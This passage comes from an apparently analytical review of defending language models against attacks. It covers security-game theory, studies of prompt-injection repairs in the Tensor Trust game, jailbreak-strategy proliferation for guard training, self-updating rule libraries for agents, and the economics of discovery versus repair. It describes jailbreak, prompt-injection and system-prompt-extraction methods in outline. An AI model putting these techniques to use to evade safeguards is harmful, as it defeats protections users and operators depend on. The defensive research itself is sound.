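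The countermeasure also relies on the attacker continuing to act on its false preferences. An attacker who claimed to value the targets equally and then attacked the first target would gain 1.5. Gan and colleagues exclude this case because the switch would reveal the deception. That is reasonable if the game continues for long enough afterwards, but revealing the deception does little for the defender if the attacker wants only one successful attack.

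### Learning payoffs and minimising regret

A defender can have almost no regret and still miss the benefit of knowing the attacker's payoffs. Suppose again that A is worth only 4 to the attacker, and that the defender uses multiplicative weights with a low learning rate. Attacks from A raise A's coverage until it passes 1/3, and the attacker then switches to B. Attacks from B bring A's coverage back below 1/3, and the attacker returns to A. A's coverage stays close to 1/3, with about four attacks from A for every five from B, and the defender loses about 4.44 per round.

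No fixed defence would have done noticeably better against those attacks, so the regret is close to zero. But holding A's coverage just above 1/3 would have kept the attacker on B and limited the loss to about 2.67. Regret doesn't reflect this because it is calculated with the sequence of attacks held fixed, even though a different defence would have led to different attacks.

Some researchers use a stricter comparison that allows for the attackers' reactions. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) describes a repeated security game by Balcan, Blum and colleagues in which a different type of attacker may appear each day. The defender knows the possible types in advance, so it can work out how each would have responded to a different defence. Its average regret then falls towards zero over time, whatever order the attackers come in.

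In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) studied a leader who knows nothing about the followers' payoffs. They proved that no method can make the leader's average regret approach zero if the leader sees only how each follower responds, but that some method can if the leader also learns each follower's payoffs after the round. A defender with an attack log is usually closer to the first case, since the log records what attackers did but not what else they would have been willing to do.

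A defender who minimises ordinary regret can also be manipulated. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) constructs a game in which a player could get only 0 by committing to a strategy against a rational opponent, but can average almost 1 per round against many standard learning methods, including multiplicative weights. Hartline explains that methods with low "swap regret" prevent such gains. These methods meet a stricter standard, under which the learner could not have done much better by replacing one option with another every time it used it.

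Even so, a defender with low ordinary regret will have an average loss at most slightly above the maximin level, whatever the attacker wants or pretends to want, because the bound depends only on the defender's own losses. A defender who relies on learned payoffs has no such guarantee if the attacker stops pretending. If the attacker has pretended that A is worth 4 when it is really worth 10, a defender who still trusts the learned payoffs will lose 6.67 to every attack on A, while one using multiplicative weights will move effort there in response.

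## How far does a repair protect against attacks unlike the one that prompted it?

In the repeated game with A, B and C, effort spent on a family worked equally well against every attack in it. The guarantees for learning defenders depend on a similar assumption. A developer repairing a real system usually starts from one attack, or a handful. The repair may stop only exact repeats, or it may also stop reworded copies, other attacks that exploit the same weakness, or even attacks from an unrelated family.

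### Repairs by players of a game

Some of the evidence comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which a language model guards each player's virtual bank account. The player writes an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. The game inserts an attacker's text between the two instructions, and the attacker wins if the model replies with only "access granted". The winner takes 5% or 10% of the balance. Players can read every attack on their account in full, see whether it worked, and rewrite their defence.

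*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. Most of the rest came from players testing texts on their own defences.

To see whether a repair also worked on related attacks, they had to decide which attacks were related, and they did this by wording. Their program breaks each text into overlapping runs of five characters and compares two texts by

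similarity = runs that appear in both texts ÷ runs that appear in either.

A text joins the most similar existing family if its similarity to that family's earliest text is at least 0.6. Otherwise it starts a new family. This sorted 271,378 distinct texts into 121,226 families.

A research assistant who didn't know the study's questions checked 130 pairs of texts from the same family. All 130 read as edited copies of each other, and 98% used the same technique. However, 73% of another 30 pairs, which the 0.6 limit had separated and a limit of 0.5 would have kept together, also used the same technique. These families are therefore narrower than the attack families discussed so far, because two attacks can exploit the same weakness in the same way and share almost no wording.

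Many owners never came back after a breach. Owners returned within a week after 27% of breaches, and in 78% of those cases they changed the defence that week. They nearly always rewrote the instructions and only occasionally switched to another model.

Attacks from the family that had caused the breach succeeded 52% of the time before the repair and 22% afterwards. That fall could have had other causes, such as a change in the underlying model that weakened the attack against everyone. Chen and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, subtracting the change that other defenders experienced over the same period. In 218 cases, attackers had used the family against the account both before and after the repair. Success against these accounts fell by 30 percentage points, from 54% to 24%, while success against other defenders fell by 2 points, from 30% to 28%, a difference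 of 28 points.

Their main estimate is slightly lower, at 24.5 points, with a 95% interval from 13.3 to 36.2. It gives more weight to cases where the difference is measured precisely and uses only the 203 cases in which the family also attacked other defenders in both periods.

The estimate depends heavily on how similar two texts must be to count as one family:

| Texts that count as the same family | Fall in success, relative to other defenders | 95% interval |
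|---|---|---|
| Identical texts only | 47.4 points | 35.9 to 60.9 |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | 37.8 points | 26.9 to 50.1 |
| Similarity of at least 0.6 | 24.5 points | 13.3 to 36.2 |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | 16.5 points | 6.2 to 29.0 |

The exact text that broke a defence succeeded 86% of the time before the repair and 36% afterwards. For the whole family of related texts, the rate fell from 52% to 22%. The family's smaller drop in percentage points is probably due in part to repairs protecting less as the wording changes. But both rates fell by about 58% in relative terms, so the drop may also be smaller partly because fewer of the related texts worked in the first place. These raw rates mix different accounts before and after the repair, so they are not enough to separate the two explanations.

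The identical text succeeded 36% of the time, which is also high. These defenders could read the attack word for word, yet many of their repairs did not reliably stop it.

The 203 cases are a small and unusual part of the 12,531 breaches. They involve heavily used families, five of which account for 45% of the weight, although leaving out any one of the five still gives an estimate between 22.1 and 29.5 points. Players also chose when to repair, and if they tended to do so after a run of bad luck, some of the improvement would have happened anyway. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant and PaLM 2, all from 2023, and newer ones may follow a rewritten instruction more consistently.

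Chen and colleagues didn't measure the success of attacks from unrelated families, which is the biggest gap for the game with A, B and C. A player who rewrote the instructions after an attack from A may have become safer against C, or more exposed to it.

Repairing one account also does nothing for the others, and the record that helps a player repair is a working copy of the attack. Within a week, 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten a player had been used by that player against someone else, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached the player. A hijack succeeds when the model grants access without the attacker needing the code, and in 23.2% of successful hijacks the attacker used a text that someone had previously tried on them. The players who reused attacks were mostly active attackers already. Chen and colleagues suggest describing the technique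 to the victim without showing the full text, though they note that this might slow repairs.

### Turning one example into a thousand

A developer can try to broaden a repair by training on more than the attack that occurred. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to building a model that resists every jailbreak from the start. The models they tested are now old, but few studies have looked so directly at how far a repair based on a single example generalises.

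The researchers asked a language model to summarise the strategy behind an observed jailbreak, then to write a new prompt that used the same strategy to request something else. They made 1,000 such attempts for each strategy, a process they call proliferation. They then used the generated prompts and an equal number of harmless ones to train a guard, a separate model that checks each prompt before the main model sees it.

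Peng and colleagues tested six attack strategies, including role-play, encoded requests and conversations that escalate gradually. They gave the guard one successful example of each strategy, then measured attack success on new prompts that used the same strategy and on variants that changed it, for example by switching to another encoding or adding misspellings. Retraining the guard cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for the observed strategies and 93.6% for the unseen variants across three main models.

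Almost all of the protection carried over to the variants, but the gap is larger than it looks from the two percentages. If both kinds of attack had started at the same success rate, then after the repair the variants would have succeeded 16 times as often as the observed strategies (6.4% of the original rate, compared with 0.4%).

Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks of both kinds together succeeded about 12% of the time. Training on the full set of generated prompts reduced this to about 1.3%. Some of those prompts were poor imitations, particularly of encoded requests, so imperfect imitations can apparently still help.

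How the defender used the examples mattered too. Another of the five methods Peng and colleagues compared used a language model to write text-matching patterns that would block the known jailbreaks. After one example of each strategy, those patterns reduced the success of observed strategies more than 15-fold. They did considerably worse than the retrained guard on the variants, presumably because an attacker can easily avoid a pattern that matches particular words by changing those words. A developer who tested only on the observed strategies would have seen much less difference between the two methods.

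Retraining the guard barely increased refusals of harmless requests, partly because Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been. They acknowledge that taking the harmless prompts for both training and testing from the same collection, WildChat, probably helped too. Users whose requests differ from those in WildChat might have noticed more refusals.

Peng and colleagues meant the unseen variants to imitate attackers who modify a jailbreak after a repair. But every variant belonged to one of the six strategies used to train the guard, so they didn't test it on a strategy left out of training. They also warn that attackers who know about the method may design attacks around it.

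### Writing rules instead of retraining

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, repaired AI agents without retraining anything. Their system, SED, keeps a library of written rules and updates it as follows:

1. After the agent finishes a task, a judge reads the whole transcript. If the agent did nothing harmful, the library stays the same.
2. If the agent did something harmful, a language model writes up to three rules that would have prevented it. Each states when it applies, which signs to look for and how to respond.
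3. The system compares each new rule with the existing ones. It merges duplicates, files specific rules under more general ones, and starts a new group when nothing similar exists.
4. Before the next task, it picks up to three rules that seem relevant and adds them to the agent's instructions, along with the general rules above them.

The general rules are meant to catch variants that the specific rules don't cover. The judge is the same model as the agent, called separately, so a disguise that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. However, the judge has the advantage of seeing what the agent eventually did.

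Le and colleagues tested SED against two automated attackers that query the defended agent and revise their prompts based on its answers. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a collection of strategies, while X-Teaming spreads an attack over several turns of conversation. The table gives attack success rates, and its fourth column gives the rate for the best of four other defences in each case.

| Model | Attacker | No defence | Best other defence | SED |
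|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

SED did best every time, but its lead was large mainly on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest of the three models when undefended. On Kimi K3 it beat the best alternative by only 1.8 and 3.4 points.

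To measure how much later repairs mattered, Le and colleagues froze the library after the first 100 harmful requests while X-Teaming kept attacking GLM-5.2. Over the whole run, the attack success rate was 23.4% without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen library and 9.4% when SED kept learning. The old rules therefore still helped against new requests, even though the attacker revised its prompts to get round them. These figures include the first 100 requests, when the two versions of SED were identical, so the gap after the freeze must have been more than four percentage points.

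Another test shows why the rules carry over. When SED showed DeepSeek V4 Flash only past successful attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 98% to 42.3%. Turning those attacks into rules lowered it to 28.1%, and organising the rules under more general ones lowered it to 17.8%. As with the generated prompts in *Rapid Response*, a description of the method protected against a wider range of attacks than a record of the attack did.

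SED cannot learn from an attack until one has succeeded. In one run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded ten times, including several times at the start, while the library was still empty. The successful attacks took a median of 11.5 attempts, compared with 3 against the undefended model. The extra attempts hinder an attacker who has to pay for each one, but not one who can make a dozen for free.

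In these tests, SED caused a modest drop in performance on legitimate tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 67.3% on legitimate tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark without a defence and 63.1% with SED. Some of the drop came from mistaken repairs. A few legitimate tasks involve steps that look harmful in isolation, and when the judge mistook one of these tasks for an attack, the resulting rule could block similar legitimate tasks later.

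Computation is harder to compare. In a test of 286 coding tasks, the agent used less computation with SED than with no defence, because it refused harmful tasks early. But that comparison leaves out the computation SED uses to learn. Over a longer series of 1,424 tasks, SED needed a judge to read every transcript, and it had to write rules after the 96 transcripts that the judge considered harmful.

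Le and colleagues also report good results on six other benchmarks. On one of them, AgentDojo, prompt injections succeeded 49.0% of the time without a defence and 0.4% with SED. But SED started every benchmark with an empty library, so it learned to defend against prompt injections from the prompt injections it faced there. These results don't show that rules learned from jailbreaks would have helped. Le and colleagues expect SED to do worse against attacks that differ substantially from past ones, since it may have no suitable rule or may fail to retrieve the one it has. They found that retrieval often failed when an attack took an unfamiliar form.

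### New to whom?

An attack can be unfamiliar because of its form or because of what it asks for. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard at the security company Sangfor that treats these as separate problems. When staff find a new jailbreak technique, they write a description of it and collect at least 30 examples, which a language model uses to generate training data. To find harmful topics that the guard has never covered, the system looks for conversations that are unusually different from its training data. These might include a plainly worded request for help running illegal gambling.

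The distinction helps to explain why some defences work well against techniques absent from their training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, which are components of a language model, to make the model refuse jailbreaks. Training on three kinds of harmful prompt (plain requests, jailbreaks written by people and jailbreaks found by automated search) gave an average rejection rate of 96.58%. Training on the plain requests alone, which contained no jailbreak technique, gave 96.44%. The defence had probably learned to respond to the harmful request rather than to the technique disguising it. If so, it may do little against a prompt injection containing an ordinary request, such as forwarding an email, that is harmful because of who is making it.

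*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) also tests a defence against attacks that share a goal, in this case making a model reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers trained a detector for such prompts on three sets of attacks and tested it on a fourth, leaving out each of the four sets in turn. It caught an average of 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks and raised no false alarms.

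These near-perfect scores need some caution. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research which found that many of the features detectors rely on are shortcuts that reveal which dataset a prompt came from. The research also found that ordinary tests overstate performance relative to tests on a dataset left out of training. The leakage test left out a whole set of attacks each time, but its harmless prompts always came from the same pool, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise that pool.

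All of these tests leave something familiar for the defence to work with:

| Test | What was new | What the defence had already met |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Reworded copies of an attack | The attack that broke the account |
| Peng and colleagues | Variants of six strategies | An example of each strategy |
| Le and colleagues, frozen library | Later requests, with revised prompts | Earlier attacks by the same automated attacker |
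| *AttentionSwitch*, plain requests only | Jailbreak techniques | Undisguised harmful requests |
| *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* | One set of attacks | Three other sets with the same goal |

A defender can't tell from a high score on one of these tests whether someone will find an attack that shares none of the familiar features. WARD-2B scored perfectly on the older web pages but let through almost every attack on the new ones.

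## How should effort be divided between finding attacks early and repairing damage quickly?

A defender can look for weaknesses before attackers find them, and it can also prepare to repair the damage quickly when an attacker finds one first. Majumdar and Chavan first ask whether continued testing and repair will eventually stop every attack, and then how much a defender should invest in each when the attacker can see that investment.

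### How long until every attack is closed?

In the first stage, testing proceeds in rounds. Call an attack open while it still works, and closed once a repair has stopped it. The main result needs three assumptions:

- in every round, testing has at least a probability p of finding each open attack;
- the defender closes every attack it finds before the next round;
- closed attacks stay closed.

An open attack survives one round with a probability of at most 1 − p, and t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − p)^t. The chance that at least one of N attacks is still open can't exceed the sum of these separate chances, N(1 − p)^t. This falls towards zero, so the defender will eventually close them all. The chance that any remain open is no more than d after

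ln(N/d) ÷ p rounds.

With 1,000 attacks, p = 0.01 and d = 0.01, this comes to 1,152 rounds. A million attacks would take only 1,843, but halving p would double either figure.

The figure for a million attacks is optimistic, because p stays at 0.01 only if testing grows with the list. In the first round, testing would have to find 10,000 attacks on average. If a round can find only one attack, p can't be more than 1/N while all N attacks are open, and the bound for 1,000 attacks rises from 1,152 rounds to 11,513.

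The third assumption matters just as much, and Majumdar and Chavan note that later training can undo earlier safety work. Suppose that in each round, testing has a 1% chance of finding each open attack, and each closed attack has a 0.1% chance of reopening. Even if testing continues indefinitely, about 91 of the 1,000 attacks will be open at any time. Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping every confirmed attack and rerunning them all after each update. The tests should also include harmless prompts that the system must accept, since otherwise a filter that blocked everything would pass.

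### Closing a whole family at once

Repairs that work on a whole family of attacks save a great deal of time. Suppose there are 100 open attacks and each round tests one of the 100 at random. When k are still open, a test finds an open attack with probability k/100, so finding one takes 100/k rounds on average. Closing all 100 one by one therefore takes an average of 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100), or about 519 rounds, including 100 for the last attack.

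If the attacks fall into ten families of ten and each repair closes a family, closing all ten families takes an average of 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 rounds. If repairs succeeded only half the time, this would double to about 59, as long as failed repairs didn't reopen anything. In the Tensor Trust records, real repairs often seem to fail to close a family.

Random testing is also unlikely to reach all families equally often. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge in which people deliberately tried to break a model's safeguards, and 51% of the adversarial dialogues used impersonation or fictional scenarios. If one of the ten families took up 51% of the tests and the others shared the rest equally, closing all ten would take about 52 rounds instead of 29. A family that came up in one test out of 1,000 would take 1,000 rounds on average to find.

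### When new attacks keep arriving

We have assumed so far that the list of attacks is fixed, but it grows whenever developers lengthen a model's context window. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender still closes each attack eventually, as long as the chance that testing finds it never falls below a fixed minimum. But there may never be a time when all the attacks are closed.

Suppose one new attack becomes possible each round, and testing has a 1% chance per round of finding each open attack. Each attack then stays open for about 100 rounds on average, so about 100 are open at any time. An attacker doesn't need any particular attack to last, because they can move to a newer one whenever the defender closes the one they are using.

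The chance of finding an attack in each round can fall over time and the attack will still certainly be found eventually, but only if the chance falls slowly enough. Suppose testing finds an attack with probability 1/t in round t, starting from the second round. The chance that it has not been found after n rounds is 1/n, which goes to zero. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the attack has a 50% chance of never being found. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender is certain to find the attack eventually if the per-round chances add up to infinity.

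An organisation can add together the chances of finding an attack through automated tests, human testers and reports of real incidents. A method that could find an attack adds little to this total if the organisation rarely uses it.

### Why no fixed set of guardrails is enough

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev's version uses statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true of some forbidden prompt.

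Suppose a checker could prove the statement for one such prompt. A program could search through all possible proofs, find this one and output the prompt. When n is large, that program is shorter than n, so the statement must be false. The checker therefore can't prove the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true of some.

Vassilev's proof doesn't quite establish its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. It shows that the checker can't prove something about the length of programs, but a filter doesn't need to know this to block a prompt. For example, a filter that blocked everything would stop every harmful prompt, though it would be useless in practice.

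*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a more relevant result. If a program counts as dangerous because of what it does, no guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run can block all the dangerous ones and allow all the others. A finite blacklist can't even block all the dangerous ones, because there are infinitely many.

Majumdar and Chavan accept that every fixed defence misses some attacks, but they let the defence change. If a defender works through an infinite list of attacks and blocks one per round, each version of the defence still misses infinitely many, but every attack is eventually blocked. Vassilev gives much the same practical advice, which is to search for new adversarial prompts and update the guardrails to cover them. Vassilev also points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits in a real context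 window.

### A race for the same weakness

The second stage is a Stackelberg game about a single weakness. The defender first commits to a discovery rate m, which determines how soon it is likely to find the weakness, and a repair rate μ, which determines how soon it is likely to end a compromise. The attacker sees both and chooses a search effort a. The attacker gets nothing if the defender finds the weakness first. Otherwise, the compromise lasts 1/μ on average.

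The attacker gains v for each unit of time that the compromise lasts. Each unit of effort costs c and adds r to the rate at which the attacker finds the weakness. All the waiting times are exponential, which means that the chance of a discovery or repair in the next moment doesn't depend on how long the wait has been so far. The attacker then wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m), and the attacker's expected payoff is

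(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

Extra effort improves the attacker's chances by less and less. The best effort is the point where a little more would cost as much as it gains, so that

vrm ÷ [μ(ra + m)²] = c.

Solving for a gives

a = [√(vrm/(cμ)) − m] ÷ r.

If the result is zero or negative, the attacker does best not to search at all. This happens when

m × μ ≥ vr/c.

The defender can therefore deter the attacker by finding weaknesses faster, repairing damage faster, or both. If better tools double the attacker's search productivity r, the product of the defender's two rates has to double as well.

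Majumdar and Chavan use an example with v = 4 and r = c = 1, so the product has to reach 4. With the repair rate fixed at 1, the attacker's best response is as follows:

| Discovery rate | Attacker's effort | Chance of a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

When a weak defender gets better at finding attacks, the attacker at first searches harder, because beating the defender used to take little effort. The chance of a compromise still falls, so a rise in attempts after a developer improves its testing doesn't mean the testing has failed.

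### What should the defender buy?

Deterring the attacker isn't always worth the expense. In the same example, both rates start at 1 and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time a compromise lasts. The defender can pay to raise either rate, and wants to minimise the total of its spending and expected losses.

From this starting point, a little more discovery reduces the expected loss by 2 per unit, and a little more repair reduces it by 6. Repair is worth more because it helps in two ways. Shorter compromises do less damage, which accounts for 4 of the 6. They also reward the attacker less, so the attacker searches less, which accounts for the other 2.

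The best plan depends on the prices:

- If a unit of discovery costs at least 2 and a unit of repair costs at least 6, the defender should buy neither.
- If discovery costs no more than 1 or repair no more than 0.25, the defender should buy enough to deter the attacker.
- Otherwise, the defender should buy some discovery, some repair or some of both, and accept that the attacker will keep trying.

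In one case that Majumdar and Chavan work out, discovery has a price of 1.5 and repair has a price of 2. The table compares their solution with the best the defender could do under other plans. Total cost is spending plus expected loss. Races without a compromise count as zero in the average compromise time.

| Plan | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of a compromise | Average compromise time | Total cost |
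|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Discovery only | 1.78 | 1 | 33% | 0.33 | 3.83 |
| Repair only | 1 | 1.65 | 36% | 0.22 | 3.03 |
| Some of both | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 0.20 | 3.03 |
| Deter the attacker | 2.31 | 1.73 | 0% | 0 | 3.43 |

The best plan combines discovery and repair, but it beats repair alone by less than 0.01. Discovery alone saves little, even though it makes compromises slightly rarer than repair alone does. Deterrence removes the loss entirely but costs about 0.40 more than the best plan.

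### Shorter compromises that are no rarer

If the discovery rate stays the same, faster repair shortens compromises and also makes them rarer, because the attacker has less to gain. But a defender who can buy fast repair may spend less on discovery, which can leave compromises as frequent as before.

In one example, the attack cost is low (c = 0.25), discovery costs 0.6 and repair costs 1.2. A defender who can improve only discovery raises its rate to 2.78, while the repair rate stays at 1. A defender who can improve both chooses a discovery rate of 1.21 and a repair rate of 2.30. The attacker's chance of success depends only on the product of the two rates and the threshold vr/c. Since the product is 2.78 for both defenders, the attacker has a 58% chance of success against either. But the average compromise time is 0.58 for the first defender and only 0.25 for the second, whose repair is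 faster.

The second defender could have kept its discovery rate at 2.78 and also bought the faster repair. That would have cut the chance of a compromise to about 37%, but the extra discovery would have cost more than it saved. The benefit of further discovery depends on the same product, so whenever a defender buys both discovery and repair, the price of discovery determines the product. Cheaper repair then changes the mix of the two but not the product.

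Majumdar and Chavan also vary the attacker's cost while keeping these prices. When effort costs the attacker only 0.125, the defender should spend only on repair. It will still be compromised about 73% of the time, but its total cost is 4.10, compared with 6.57 if it could buy only discovery. Deterrence becomes the best choice once effort costs 0.6, and at a cost of 4 the defender's starting rates are enough to deter the attacker. In this example, the case for repair is stronger when attacks cost the attacker less.

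### The price of deterrence

The idea of comparing the cost of deterrence with its benefit is older. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, call the spending needed to keep an attacker away the "price of deterrence". In their model, the defender spends money to lower the probability s that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker then decides how many attempts to make, paying c for each and gaining G if at least one succeeds. The attacker makes no attempts if

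s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G).

In one of their examples, an attempt costs the attacker $10,000, and a breach is worth $100,000 to the attacker and costs the defender the same amount. To deter attacks, the defender has to bring the success rate s down to about 9.5%. If attempts initially succeed 50% of the time, deterrence costs about $24,000. At 79% it costs about $90,000, which is slightly better than doing nothing. At 81% it costs about $102,000, while a defender who does nothing expects to lose about $94,000. The defender's best spending therefore drops from about $90,000 to nothing when the initial success rate rises from 79% to 81%.

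Making attempts only somewhat less likely to succeed costs more than it saves in this example, because the attacker responds by making more of them. Reducing the success rate of each attempt from 80% to 50% costs the defender about $21,000. The attacker then increases the number of attempts from about 1.7 to 2.8 (the model allows fractions), so the defender's expected loss falls by only about $8,000.

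In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender's best spending changes gradually, and partial protection is often best. Partial spending can also be best in Ebel and Mitra's model if they use a different formula for how money reduces s. Whether partial spending is best therefore depends on how protection responds to spending, which neither pair of researchers measured in a real system.

Ebel and Mitra also compare their results with an older model by Gordon and Loeb, in which the attacker doesn't react to the defence. In that model, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the expected loss, which would be about $29,000 for the system with the 79% success rate. If the attacker does react, the best amount is three times that limit.

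Cheap attempts make deterrence much more expensive. If an attempt cost $10 instead of $10,000, the defender would have to reduce s to about 0.01%. For the system where half the attempts initially succeed, that reduction would cost about $123,000, which is more than the breach would.

### How far to trust the model

Majumdar and Chavan say their numbers are illustrative and not based on data about real attacks. Their simulation of the races gave results close to their predictions, such as a compromise rate of 33.4% where the formula gives 33.3%. But the simulation used the same waiting times and costs as the theory, so it checks the algebra without testing the assumptions behind it.

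One of those assumptions matters a great deal for deterrence. The attacker pays for all the effort in advance, even if the defender finds the weakness almost immediately. Suppose instead that the attacker pays c per unit of effort for as long as the search lasts. The expected payoff becomes

a × (vr/μ − c) ÷ (ra + m).

If vr/μ is greater than c, the attacker's payoff rises with effort, so the attacker should search as hard as possible whatever the discovery rate. The defender can then deter the attacker only by raising the repair rate to vr/c. The true costs probably lie in between, since an attacker may buy tools in advance but can stop paying for queries at any time.

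The value of fast repair also depends on the kind of harm. The model makes the loss proportional to the length of the compromise, which suits an intruder who keeps reading a company's email. But if a jailbreak produces dangerous instructions, the attacker still has them after the developer fixes the weakness. Faster repair doesn't reduce harm that happens all at once, so the defender has to rely on finding the weakness first.

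Attackers may also spend effort on staying hidden, which would slow repair. *Optimal Security Investments in a Prevention and Detection Game* includes this option, but in Majumdar and Chavan's model attackers can choose only how hard to search.

The game covers one opportunity and doesn't let the attacker switch to another attack family, which is its most serious limitation for a defender with an incomplete list. Suppose the defender has a discovery rate of 4 against family A, which is enough to deter attacks from A when the repair rate is 1. Its tests aren't designed to find family C, so its discovery rate there is only 0.25. An attacker who can switch will search for a weakness in C and succeed 75% of the time.

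Faster repair can help against both families if the same staff and tools can end either kind of compromise. Raising the repair rate to 4 would reduce the chance of a compromise through C from 75% to 50%, and the average compromise time from 0.75 to 0.125. That is a reason to favour repair when the list of attacks may be incomplete, provided the defender notices unfamiliar compromises as quickly as familiar ones. But if testing could never find C, the product of the two rates would be zero however fast the repairs were, and the attacker would always have a reason to search.

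## What can a defender do about attacks it cannot list?

Testing and repair both depend on someone eventually finding the attack. A defender can also put effort into protection that works without knowing which attack is coming. Suppose a general safeguard stops half of the attacks of every kind per unit of effort. It works independently of the protection against specific attacks, so an attack has to get past both.

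The defender puts 0.35 of its unit of effort into the safeguard, 0.40 into family A and 0.25 into family B. The safeguard then stops 17.5% of all attacks, and the expected losses are:

- from A, 10 × 0.60 × 0.825 = 4.95;
- from B, 8 × 0.75 × 0.825 = 4.95;
- from the unknown C, 6 × 0.825 = 4.95.

Without the safeguard, the defender would lose 6 to C. Protecting against C raises the worst loss from a known attack from 4.44 to 4.95. The result is slightly better than the 5.11 that a defender with a complete list but no safeguard would lose.

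The gain depends on how good the safeguard is, which is hard to know in advance. The table shows the worst loss from A, B and C for three levels of effort on the safeguard, with the remaining effort divided as well as possible between A and B.

| Effort on the safeguard | If it stops 50% per unit | If it stops 20% per unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| 35% | 4.95 | 5.58 |
| 80% | 4.80 | 6.72 |

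A defender who was sure of having the better safeguard would spend 80% on it, but would lose more than with no safeguard at all if it turned out to be the worse one. Spending 35% would help in either case.

The safeguard's independence from the specific protection also matters, because two filters trained on the same examples may stop the same attacks. If the safeguard stopped only those attacks from A and B that the specific protection would have stopped anyway, A and B would each cause a loss of 6, and the worst loss would be no lower than before.

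### Training on one set of attacks and facing another

The designer of a general safeguard needs some reason to expect that protection against familiar attacks will extend to others. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) give one for image classifiers in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. Their source threat model, S, is the set of altered images that training covers, and their target threat model, T, is the set that the attacker can use. The attacker is unforeseen when T contains everything in S and more. In the proof about promised and actual loss, the full set of attacks likewise contains everything in the assumed set and more.

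They divide a classifier into two parts. A feature extractor, h, turns an image into a list of numbers, and a simpler classifier turns those numbers into a label. The variation of h is

V(h, T) = average over images of [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ].

This is the furthest apart that the features of two permitted versions of the same image can be. Dai and colleagues prove that

loss on T − loss on S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T),

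where σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. To see why, take the most damaging version of an image in T and the most damaging one in S. Both belong to T, so their features are no further apart than the variation, and the two limits turn that distance into a maximum difference in loss.

The defender can't measure V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that variation on S limits variation on T, through what they call an expansion function. If such a function exists, the designer can lower the limit on T by making the features steadier on S. They add a penalty to adversarial training for this purpose:

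λ × [ max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖ ],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This depends on the expansion function existing. It can't exist in general if S contains only the unaltered image, because every model then has zero variation on S, however much its features change on T. Dai and colleagues prove that it exists for certain linear feature extractors when the attacks are bounded pixel changes. For neural networks they have only measurements. Across 315 saved versions of one network for each source, variation on T stayed below a straight-line function of variation on S, but all of those attacks were bounded in L∞ or L2 norm. A network's features could still be steady under small pixel changes and vary greatly when someone warps the image.

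The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a small image classifier. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 contains small pictures in 100 classes. In the last column, the attacker can use the training attack, stronger L∞ and L2 attacks, warping or recolouring, and picks whichever is worst for the classifier on each picture.

| Pictures and training attack | Penalty | No attack | Training attack | Worst attack |
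|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | No | 82.8% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | Yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | No | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | Yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 11.8% |
| ImageNette, L∞ | No | 80.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| ImageNette, L∞ | Yes | 78.0% | 50.8% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | No | 54.9% | 22.7% | 2.4% |
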